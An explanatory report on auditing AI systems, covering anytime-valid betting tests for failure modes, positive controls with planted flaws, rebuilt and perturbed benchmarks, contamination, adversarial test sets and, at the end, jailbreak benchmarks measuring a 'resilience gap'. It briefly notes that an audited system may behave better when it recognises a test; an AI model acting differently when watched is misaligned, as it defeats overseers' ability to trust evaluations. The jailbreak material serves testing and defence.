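In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) test whether the system has a failure mode instead of estimating averages. Their definition of a failure mode adds a minimum size. The subgroup must make up at least a share ε of real use, and the system's average score on it must be below a pass mark *q*.

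Without a minimum size, a single wrong answer would count as a failure mode, so every system that ever makes a mistake would have one. Zhou and colleagues set this minimum, ε, to 5 percent in their experiments. At the bank, that would rule out conversations about the accounts of customers who have died, which make up 1 percent of all conversations, so an auditor who cares about them needs a smaller ε.

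The definition is stricter than it looks because it allows any collection of inputs, including one that nobody could describe. Suppose the assistant always gives the same answer to the same message, and a group contains every message it gets wrong plus enough others to make up 5 percent of traffic. With a pass mark of 0.9, this group is a failure mode whenever the assistant's overall failure rate exceeds 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. No auditor could pick out such a group before seeing the answers, so in practice auditors search groups that a person or a program can identify in advance.

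Zhou and colleagues then set up two null hypotheses:

- The *model's null* is that every subgroup with a share of at least ε scores *q* or higher. Rejecting it means that the system is not robust.
- The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will settle on failure modes within a budget of *m* cases and stay on them. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The two hypotheses can't both be true, because an auditor can't settle on a failure mode that doesn't exist, but both are false if the assistant has a failure mode that this auditor won't find. An audit is inconclusive if it runs out of cases before rejecting either hypothesis.

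### Testing by betting

To test the model's null, the auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the assistant:

1. Choose a subgroup, using anything learned so far.
2. Draw a case from it at random.
3. Grade the answer. Multiply the stake by the probability of that grade at the pass rate the auditor suspects, divided by its probability at the pass mark.
4. Reject the model's null if the stake has reached 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. Otherwise, go on or give up.

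Suppose the pass mark is 0.9 and the auditor suspects a pass rate of 0.7. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. With α at 5 percent, the auditor rejects the claim of robustness when the stake reaches 20. Three straight failures bring it to 27, so three cases can be enough. Successes along the way raise the number of failures required:

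| Failures | Most successes allowed | Total cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | 20 |
| 7 | 18 | 25 |

The method works because bets against a robust system aren't profitable on average. If the chosen group scores exactly 0.9, each bet multiplies the stake by an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 = 1. If the group scores higher, the average is less than 1. This is true of every group the auditor might choose, so it doesn't matter how earlier results influenced the choice. A stake that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, since otherwise gamblers who quit at 20 would profit on average. This result is called Ville's inequality, and the running stake is an example of an *e-process*.

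The 5 percent limit covers the whole run, however long it lasts, so the auditor can look at the stake after every case. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), which develops a test of this type for survival data, the limit also holds if funding runs out or nobody knows the stopping rule, as long as the decision to stop doesn't depend on future data. Testers can also multiply the results of separate trials of the same null hypothesis. If the bank's first auditor stops with a stake of 8, a second auditor can continue from that stake.

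In exchange for this freedom, the betting test requires stronger evidence than an ordinary test. In an ordinary test with eight cases fixed in advance, three failures would be significant, with a p-value of 0.038. The betting test requires three failures in four cases. Stopping early can still save a lot of work. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways of telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The best test of fixed size needs 280 tosses to keep both kinds of error at 5 percent, while a sequential test that uses the same type of bet stops after about 139 on average.

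If the bank's suspicion is right and the group really scores 0.7, the auditor needs between 20 and 27 cases on average to reject the model's null. The same bet is poor at catching milder problems. The stake tends to shrink whenever the true score is above about 0.81, so the auditor would probably never reject the null for a group that scores 0.85, even though that is also a failure mode.

Zhou and colleagues therefore test two refinements. The first adjusts the bet to the failure rate estimated from the results so far. The second spreads the initial stake over many possible starting points, which helps an auditor who needs time to learn where the failures are. Without this spreading, 20 successes at the start would shrink the stake to 0.007, and eight straight failures would then be needed to reach 20.

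### When the auditor can declare a pass

An auditor can report a failure mode after three cases but can't declare a pass before testing all *m* cases in the budget. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before then, the probability that a valid test correctly declares a pass is no higher than its permitted probability of wrongly declaring one. Their proof compares two searches whose results are identical until case *m*, where only one finds a failure mode.

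From case *m* on, the auditor runs a second bet, in which successes increase the stake. With a pass mark of 0.9 and a bet on 0.95, each success multiplies the stake by 1.056 and each failure halves it. The stake reaches 20 after 56 successes in a row. With a budget of 40, the earliest possible pass comes at case 95.

This pass only rejects the claim that every group the auditor chose from case *m* onwards was a failure mode. A poor auditor who keeps choosing groups that the assistant handles well will easily reject that claim, even if the assistant has a serious flaw elsewhere. The 5 percent limit on errors doesn't protect against this, because both nulls are false here and the pass counts as a correct conclusion.

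A pass certifies robustness only if the auditor's strategy is *asymptotically consistent*, meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the groups the auditor chooses eventually score below the pass mark. Zhou and colleagues prove that with such an auditor, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows, so passing the audit becomes equivalent to being robust. One strategy that qualifies is to sample at random and train a model to predict where the failures are. Another is to use bandit algorithms, which divide their attempts between options that look promising and options they have barely tried. Human experts may find a flaw much faster but offer no such guarantee, so Zhou and colleagues suggest combining them with a consistent strategy.

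The theorem describes what happens in the limit. It doesn't tell the bank whether 40 cases are enough for its assistant, or 40,000.

### Drawing cases at random or writing them

The auditor may choose the subgroup for any reason, but the second step of the betting procedure requires drawing the case from it at random, in the proportions of real use. The null hypothesis is that the assistant answers at least 90 percent of refund questions correctly. If an expert instead picks the three hardest refund questions they can think of and the assistant fails them all, the failures are real and the bank should fix them. But the resulting stake of 27 is not evidence that the assistant falls below 90 percent, because a system that meets the pass mark could easily fail three questions selected for their difficulty.

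An auditor with a pool of real messages can meet this condition by selecting the refund questions and sampling from them at random. A new product may have no such pool, in which case the auditor has to write cases or have a language model generate them. Zhou and colleagues say the auditor then needs to know that the group makes up at least a share ε of real use, which is plausible with good prior knowledge. They say the auditor also needs to produce cases in the group's natural proportions, which is much harder.

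They recommend describing such an audit as a test on whatever distribution the writer or generator produces. A rejection shows that the system does badly on some group, which may be smaller than ε in real use. If the auditor finds no failures, the result applies only to the generator's biased version of the population. Suppose the bank's staff write refund questions in full sentences, while customers send "wheres my money". Good results on the staff's questions don't show that the assistant can handle the customers' messages.

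### Simulated flaws and clinical notes

For their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues took the 448 questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and physics, and simulated systems with known accuracy on them. The pass mark was 0.85. Flawed systems were worse at chemistry:

| Simulated flaw | Accuracy in chemistry |
| --- | --- |
| Large | 0.25–0.40 |
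| Medium | 0.50–0.75 |
| Small | 0.60–0.77 |
| None | 0.92–0.96 |

Each audit ran 100 times, with up to 250 questions per run. The adaptive auditor was a program that received the text of each question but not its subject label, and retrained after every answer to predict where the system would fail. It found the flaws more often than two strategies fixed in advance, one that sampled evenly from the known groups and one that learned from 30 extra questions and then stopped. Combining both refinements of the bet gave the best results. An "oracle" given the flaw's location could reject the model's null hypothesis in as few as 15 to 25 cases.

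The strategies fixed in advance often passed flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues say that these verdicts are mathematically correct, since the systems did pass those audits, but that readers could easily mistake them for a sign of robustness. When there was no flaw, all the methods usually declared a pass, but the better searchers took longer because they kept finding the weaker groups, and confirming that a group is above the pass mark takes more cases when the margin is small.

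Within each subject and level, every question had the same chance of a wrong answer, so the experiment couldn't show what goes wrong when an auditor picks unusually hard questions from one of these groups instead of random ones.

The second experiment tested a real language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with the experts 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent by category and was lowest for identifying high-priority patients. The overall figure is above the pass mark of 83 percent, but 11 of the 28 categories fall below it.

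The adaptive auditor again did better than the strategies fixed in advance, and it sampled the worst categories most (the correlation between a category's accuracy and its sampling frequency was −0.84). Only an auditor who already knew which categories were weak did better. Each category makes up only 3.6 percent of the comparisons, below the 5 percent minimum for a failure mode, so the auditor has to combine even the worst category with others. The test used one pipeline and a small set of notes, with 40 simulated audits per method, but it shows that an auditor can find weak groups in real data without being told where they are.

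### Searching through old results

Auditors also search for failures in results they already have. With enough ways to divide the cases, some group will look bad by chance, so picking the worst one exaggerates the problem. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, therefore look for patterns in one half of the results and check them in the other. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions about documents containing linked tables. Some questions required a longer chain of look-ups than others, and in the first half of the results the error rate on these questions was 67 percentage points higher. In the second half, the gap was 48 points.

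On samples from two public benchmarks, their method confirmed no patterns. This could mean that the model's errors were spread evenly, so they tested whether the method would find a pattern planted in simulated data. When errors were 5 to 15 points more common in one group, it confirmed the pattern less than 10 percent of the time. It reached 80 percent only when the gap was about 36 to 47 points. The benchmark result is therefore almost no evidence about whether moderate differences exist. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits whether a model has an advantage on the published form of benchmark questions, reports that at its smallest sample size the audit never detected a planted advantage of up to ten points.

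### How much a failed search is worth

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for a clean pass to searches. Let *q*₁ be the probability that a search succeeds against a flawed system, and *q*₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. (Neither has anything to do with the pass mark *q*.) A failed search multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by

(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

Kaur measures the *discrimination* of a search in bits, where one bit halves the odds. The table shows how the odds change when the auditor repeats a search independently and never succeeds.

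| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Failed searches | Odds of a flaw | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | × 0.11 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | × 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | × 0.13 | 2.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | × 1 | 0 |

How much a search for failures reveals depends on how often it succeeds against flawed systems compared with acceptable ones. If the two rates are equal, the result carries no information. If the search succeeds against 90 percent of flawed systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones, a success multiplies the odds of a flaw by 9. If it instead succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable systems, a success multiplies those odds by only 1.06. Five unsuccessful searches of this second kind are also weaker evidence that a system is acceptable than one unsuccessful search of the first kind.

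A good search can take far less work than testing on a large corpus. Kaur calculates that matching the 3.17 bits from one failed search would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, if the flawed system fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur doesn't claim that any published method achieves them.

Published attack success rates can't replace this pair of numbers, because they resemble *q*₁ at best and leave out *q*₀. They also depend on the threat model, the choice of harmful requests and the judge, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*.

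The betting test bounds *q*₀ in Kaur's formula but not *q*₁. If "success" means that the stake reaches 20, *q*₀ is at most 5 percent, provided that the auditor drew the cases properly. An audit that finds nothing then reduces the odds of a flaw by about 90 percent if *q*₁ is 0.9, but by at most 10 percent if *q*₁ is 0.1.

### Positive controls

To measure *q*₁, the auditor needs a *positive control*, a system known to have the flaw. The bank could make a copy of its assistant that sometimes leaks balances, give it to the auditors without telling them about the change, and see whether they find the leak. Kaur says that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches find the flaws in them.

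A few controls give only a rough estimate of *q*₁. If the bank's auditors find the leak in nine out of ten separate trials, *q*₁ could still plausibly be as low as 0.61. A failed search would then cut the odds of a flaw to about four tenths of what they were, rather than one tenth.

The auditor also needs clean systems to measure *q*₀. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, used both clean and flawed systems. They trained eight models to predict the outcomes of stroke patients and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that worked backwards. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each, with access only to their predictions and without being told which were flawed. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed copies.

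The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. If success means listing any problem, *q*₀ is therefore 0.875, and a reported problem hardly changes the odds that somebody planted a flaw. The auditor's report becomes far more informative, with no extra queries, if success means that the first problem on the list passes an automatic check against the model. This happened in at least 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models and in 6 of the 24 on clean ones.

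A positive control shows only that a search can find flaws like the planted one. GPT-6 Astra missed only the smallest of the reversed risk factors, but the prompt had listed the three kinds of problem to look for. Liu and Yang say that their study therefore doesn't show what the auditor would find without being told what kind of flaw to look for. The system under audit may also behave better when it recognises a test. Kaur notes that *q*₁ measured on the control would then be too high for the real target.

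### Counting campaigns

The formula also depends on what counts as one search. If an expert sends the assistant 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, the whole sequence is one *campaign*, which Kaur counts as one trial. The messages aren't independent, because a bad idea at the start can waste all of them, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence against a flaw. With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds of a flaw by 9, but treating just ten of its messages as separate campaigns would divide them by about 3.5 billion.

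The betting test can update its stake after every case without breaking this rule, because each case is a new random draw from a group chosen beforehand and the model's null limits the chance of failure on every draw. No such limit applies to the chance that a search misses a flaw, which depends on the whole strategy. If the betting test ends without a rejection, the entire run counts as one failed campaign.

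For a second trial, the auditor has to start again with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur suggests a different operator or a new random seed, but a new seed may not be enough. In Liu and Yang's study, the three runs on each flawed model were separate sessions, but either all three found the planted flaw or all three missed it. Liu and Yang therefore treat the 72 runs as 24 independent results, which gives a 95 percent interval of 80 to 99 percent for the detection rate. The bank would have the same problem if it hired three contractors who worked from the same list of known tricks.

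## Controlled experiments: what happens when a familiar test set is rebuilt, reworded or shifted

Researchers measure how much a score depends on the particular test cases by changing a well-known test set and running the same models on both versions. The mildest change is to collect new cases by the original method. Editing the wording or the numbers is a larger change, and testing on cases from other places, times or populations is larger still.

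If the score falls, the new cases may be harder. The model may also be sensitive to details that shouldn't matter, or its developers may have trained or tuned it on the old cases. An auditor would draw a different conclusion from each explanation, and many of the experiments can't fully separate the three.

### New cases from the old recipe

For about a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on two sets of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model they tested was less accurate on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, so chance accounts for only about one point either way.

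The newest models tended to lose the least accuracy on the new test set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If years of tuning on the same test pictures had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that scored 70 percent on the old set would score about 57.5 on the new one, and a model that scored 80 would score about 68.6. Tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

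They think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. Crowd workers had to select the images that showed, say, a goldfish, and the team recorded what share of workers selected each image. From one pool of candidate photographs, they built three test sets, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
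| --- | --- | --- |
| To match the shares in the original set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks in the study. Even the matched set may have been harder than the original. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that measurements of an image's selection share are inexact. If a pool contains many mediocre images and only about ten workers judge each one, some of those images will reach 70 percent by luck, and a set matched on these measurements will be harder than the measurements indicate.

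The bank would have the same difficulty if it rebuilt its corpus from this year's conversations. Some staff might discard confusing messages while others kept them, all believing they were following last year's method, and the resulting corpora could have very different failure rates.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had better evidence about difficulty. They rebuilt GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by having people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's release also each scored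 about the same on both sets.

Since the new problems were no harder for people, a lower score on them suggests that a model had an advantage on the old ones. Scores fell by up to 8 points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size, but the scores of the leading models of 2024 barely fell.

### Changing the numbers, the wording or the story

Researchers can also edit old cases instead of collecting new ones. A *contrast set* groups a case with slightly altered versions of it. Some edits, such as a typo in "block my card", should not change the right answer, while others, such as "don't block my card", should. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call comparisons within such groups contrastive evaluations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, and warn that averages can hide the differences these comparisons reveal.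 If an edit turns 30 of the bank's right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 60 outcomes changed.

The best-known experiment of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. Gemma2-9B scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Since every set used the same 100 templates, the model must have solved some of them in one version and failed them in another. The gap doesn't show that some sets were harder, because a model with an 85 percent chance of solving each question would, by luck alone, have a gap of about 16 points between its best and worst of 50 sets.

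For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range of the model's scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected contamination, and argued more broadly that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Their method treats versions of the same problem as related, which matters for the same reason as it did for the bank's 50 templates. Eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Chance alone would produce a significant result for about one model in 20, so the effect is probably real in some of them. But with only 100 templates, a non-significant result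 doesn't show that the other 12 models were stable.

Newer models still lose a little accuracy on altered problems. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, tested 14 configurations of models up to GPT-5.1. They used existing variants of GSM8K and also changed the stories around the problems while keeping the calculation and the answer. For example, a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour.

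| Change to the problems | Average accuracy lost, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| Mixture of rewording, distractions and changed arithmetic (GSM-Plus) | 5.4 |
| GSM-Symbolic with a new story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus with a new story | 13.5 |

GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort, one of the newest models tested, had the largest drop on GSM-Symbolic, at 5.2 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues had already found negligible drops for the older GPT-4o, so the drops have not shrunk steadily towards zero with newer models.

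The figures for new stories depend partly on how the problems were filtered. Singh and colleagues discarded many of the rewritten problems that three other models had all solved, which left a harder mix. At the filter's strictest setting, the average relative loss on the combined changes was about 28 percent. As with the ImageNet pictures, the rule for keeping cases strongly affects the size of the drop.

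The effect of irrelevant information does seem to have shrunk. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' 2024 experiment, adding a single clause that looked relevant but wasn't reduced performance by up to 65 percent. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 problems and made 4,473 altered versions, most of them graded by how severe the change was. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed well despite irrelevant sentences and padding, while GPT-4o mini did not. The comparison between the two experiments is rough because the added sentences were different.

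All four models that Golsefid tested still had other weaknesses. Each lost more than a fifth of its normal accuracy at some level of conflicting instructions, and each did badly on problems with an impossible premise because it calculated an answer instead of objecting. A bank customer might similarly ask for a refund of a payment made on 31 February. Edits that preserve the right answer can't reveal this weakness, because the right response to an impossible premise is to say that the question makes no sense.

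Rewording changes rankings less than it changes scores. Romanou and colleagues measured the change in rankings with rank correlations, where 1 means the order of the models stays the same. For prompts without worked examples, the correlation was 0.91 when they disturbed punctuation and spacing and 0.80 when they removed common words such as "the". Fairly stable rankings help someone choosing between models, but an auditor usually has to judge whether one system meets a fixed standard, so the size of the drop in score matters more.

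### Altered medical questions

Some edits change the task as well as the wording. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from a medical exam and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of the questions. The accuracy of six models fell by between 8.8 and 38.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 lost the least and Llama 3.3 70B the most, falling from 81 to 43 percent.

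Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns. But choosing "none of the other answers" requires a model to reject every alternative, which may be harder than recognising one good answer. They didn't test doctors on the altered questions, so the experiment can't show how much the new format contributed to the drops.

Removing information avoids this problem, because a model that relies on the information should do much worse without it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks and reports that they often still picked the right answer when the image was missing. Correct answers to those questions can't show that a model reads medical images. The bank could run the same check by withholding the account data from a test case. If the assistant still gives the right answer about the customer's overdraft,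 the case doesn't test whether it can use the account-lookup tool.

### New places, times and populations

Edits to a test set usually change one thing at a time, while real use can change many things at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together datasets with shifts that arise in real use, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from later years and tissue slides from another hospital.

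In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested models on several of these datasets and on variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most cases, models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the relationship was close enough to predict one accuracy from the other. This relationship held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

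A predictable drop can still be large. On Recht and colleagues' pictures, ordinary accuracy predicted the new accuracy very well, but the models still lost over ten points. To use such a line, an auditor also has to find where it lies by running other models on both kinds of data. The bank could try this with several older assistants, but if they all passed nearly everything in the corpus, their scores would be too similar to fit a line.

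The relationship was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for the tissue slides. Auditors cannot tell from an ordinary test score whether a particular shift is one of these exceptions.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A line fitted to models of very different quality is little help in comparing models with the same score. D'Amour and colleagues studied such models, and their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is how long people stay infectious. A disease that spreads fast but has a short infectious period can produce the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly and has a longer one. Two forecasts can therefore fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

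A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept aside for testing. To see whether this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as a model's starting values. They then compared the resulting models on ordinary tests and on *stress tests*, whose inputs are designed to check a specific property.

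| Task | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images (ResNet-50) | 50 | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% accuracy, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Classifying images (BiT, a larger model) | 30 | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | Changed contrast: 46.2% accuracy, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Rating the similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings of 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation between the model's gender associations and real employment figures of 0.3 to 0.7 |
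| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0 to 96.5% accuracy | The same correlation, 0.26 to 0.51 |

Among the ResNet-50 copies, accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. This variation matters more than the fall in accuracy, which would have been expected because pixelated images are harder. The small differences in ordinary accuracy were also little help in predicting which copy would do best on pixelated images.

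Results on different stress tests were also mostly unrelated. In experiments where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a copy that handled negations well wasn't reliably better at handling misleading differences in length. Jeon and colleagues found that models robust to one shift tend to be robust to others, but they compared models trained with different algorithms, and an auditor can't count on the same pattern among near-identical copies.

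The pattern also appeared in medical systems. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the ordinary test. Another model predicted kidney injury from hospital records. When the team shifted the recorded time of day and removed some blood tests, the patients whose predictions changed were mostly different from one copy to the next. The team also built 1,000 genetic risk scores that did about equally well on British patients. Their performance on the British test set was only weakly correlated with their performance on people from other backgrounds (a rank correlation of 0.135).

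Of the experiments in this section, this one matters most for interpreting a pass. Two systems can share a design, training data and a test score, and differ only in a property that the test didn't measure. That difference is harder to notice than a new camera or a new savings account, which an auditor may spot and ask for cases to cover. Suppose the bank's supplier trains ten copies of the assistant and all ten pass the 1,000 cases. One may handle typing errors well and another badly. More cases of the same kind won't tell them apart if both keep passing, so the bank has to test typing errors directly.

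The bank also has to test the exact version it will use. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to its design or training method. If the supplier retrains the assistant next month on the same data, its score on the ordinary test will probably be about the same, but the bank can't assume that it will handle typing errors the same way.

These models are from 2020 or earlier and did much narrower jobs than modern assistants, so the sizes of the differences don't apply to today's assistants. But the experiments varied only small details of training, and D'Amour and colleagues expect that varying more of them would have revealed larger differences.

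### Test cases in the training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test cases, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It differs from brittleness, since a contaminated model may handle typos well and a model that has never seen the test may still fail when the numbers in a question change. Either problem can lower a model's score on a new test set, so a drop alone isn't enough to show contamination.

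Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score on the rebuilt set, which is what memorisation would produce. The relationship was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation.

Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence of memorisation while checking their rewritten problems. In some faulty problems, the numbers had changed but the answer key hadn't, and models still gave the old answer, which they wouldn't have reached by working through the new numbers. Rewriting also lowered models' scores by about 5 percent on a reasoning benchmark from 2022, by a negligible amount on one from 2024, and not at all on one from November 2025. This fits the idea that models had memorised the older material,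 although the three benchmarks also test different skills.

A contaminated model can still solve problems it hasn't seen. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the rebuilt arithmetic set but solved over half of the new problems. Exposed tests also don't always inflate scores. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy, with no detectable difference between published questions and new ones written by experts. However, scores that close to the maximum left little room for a difference to show.

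The main defence is to keep the test cases private. Zhang and colleagues withheld their problems from publication at first and set aside a few extra in case the rest leaked. They couldn't keep the set fully secret, because testing a commercial model meant sending it the questions. The bank's conversations aren't on the internet, but the supplier may have used last year's chats to train the assistant. The bank should ask about this before the audit, because a perfect score on chats the assistant was trained on would be weak evidence that it can handle new customers.

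### Test sets built from one model's failures

When models pass nearly every case in a test set, researchers often build a harder one from the cases that a particular model gets wrong. Bowman, in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, objects that the chosen model then scores zero by design, and similar models score badly because they share its mistakes. A person tested only on questions they had already answered wrongly or debatably would also score zero, whatever their ability.

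Building a test set from one system's failures also distorts rankings. Suppose two suppliers offer the bank assistants A and B. Each fails on 50 of the 1,000 messages in the full corpus, so both score 95 percent, and ten of the failures are shared. On a test set made only of A's failures, A scores zero and B scores 80 percent. On a set made only of B's failures, the scores are reversed.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 models as adversaries. They filtered out easy cases, altered cases automatically, and used datasets in which people had written questions to fool a model. All three approaches could make tests harder, but the choice of adversary could considerably change how the other models ranked. In smaller experiments on the human-written datasets, they also found that the adversary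 itself scored disproportionately badly. The filter also kept too many cases on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the "failures" may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions.

Singh and colleagues' filter raises a milder version of this worry, because their main comparison left out the three filtering models but included other GPT and Llama models. On the rewritten GSM8K problems, scores fell less on average for the GPT models than for the Gemini models, and more for the Llama models, so there is no consistent sign that the filter disadvantaged relatives of the filtering models.

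Supporters of dynamic data collection reply that a fixed test set eventually becomes too easy, while collectors can keep looking for new failures as models improve. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, make a similar case for software agents that keep altering medical questions until a model gets them wrong. They argue that models can't memorise questions that don't exist until the test. Because the agents target each model separately, no model loses points for resembling another. But each model therefore gets different questions, and its failure rate depends on how good the agents are as well as on the model.

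Bowman accepts adversarial collection for producing training data, analysing a model's behaviour and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. It can also help people decide which kinds of case to include in a test that they then write and check carefully. Unqualified people can instead serve as the adversary, which makes the questions hard without targeting any particular model.

The objection is weaker for an audit of a single system, where a confirmed failure counts however the auditor found it. The bank should be more careful when comparing suppliers. If it tests their products on messages that its current assistant got wrong, a rival product with different weaknesses will score better than an upgraded version of the current one, even if the two would fail equally often with real customers.

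## Controlled experiments: fixed attack sets and attacks that adapt

Auditors can test a system's resistance to misuse by making plainly harmful requests, by altering those requests with a fixed set of known attacks, or by letting an attacker repeatedly adjust the attack based on the system's responses. Systems usually do worse on each successive test, so a claim that a system "resists misuse" means little unless the auditor says which test it passed.

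At the bank, a customer might make a plainly harmful request by simply asking for a neighbour's balance. The known attacks would be tricks that have worked on other chatbots, and the adaptive attacker would be a fraudster who reads each refusal and tries something else. Testers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour under a stated procedure and budget.

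### The resilience gap

A *jailbreak* is an input from a user that aims to get round a system's safety constraints. MLCommons, an industry association that develops shared benchmarks, measures how much jailbreaks weaken a system with its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present the draft version, 0.5. For text systems, MLCommons describes a procedure that comes down to five steps:

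1. Send the system 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm.
2. Have a language model grade each answer as violating or non-violating. The share of non-violating answers is the safety score.
3. Apply every attack in a fixed collection to every request, and send the altered requests to the system.
4. Have the same model grade the new answers, with the original request as context.
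5. Subtract the score under attack from the safety score. The difference is the *resilience gap*.

Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text systems and published the results without naming the systems. The average safety score fell from 79.9 to 60.1 percent under attack, and MLCommons notes that every system scored lower. On the benchmark's five-grade scale, 29 systems dropped one grade, six dropped two and four kept their grade.

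The gap can mislead if it is reported without the two underlying scores, because a system that complied with every harmful request would have no gap. Of the 12 categories, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest score under attack, at 52.9 percent. The systems were already doing badly on plain requests in that category, so their scores had less room to fall.

The grader may make different errors under attack, so using it for both scores doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Goel and colleagues checked it on 921 labelled items altered with the attacks. It missed 17.1 percent of the violating answers and wrongly flagged 29.7 percent of the acceptable ones. Its false alarm rate must have been lower on plain requests, because it flagged only 20.1 percent of all the answers to those. Part of the gap between the two scores may therefore come from the grader.

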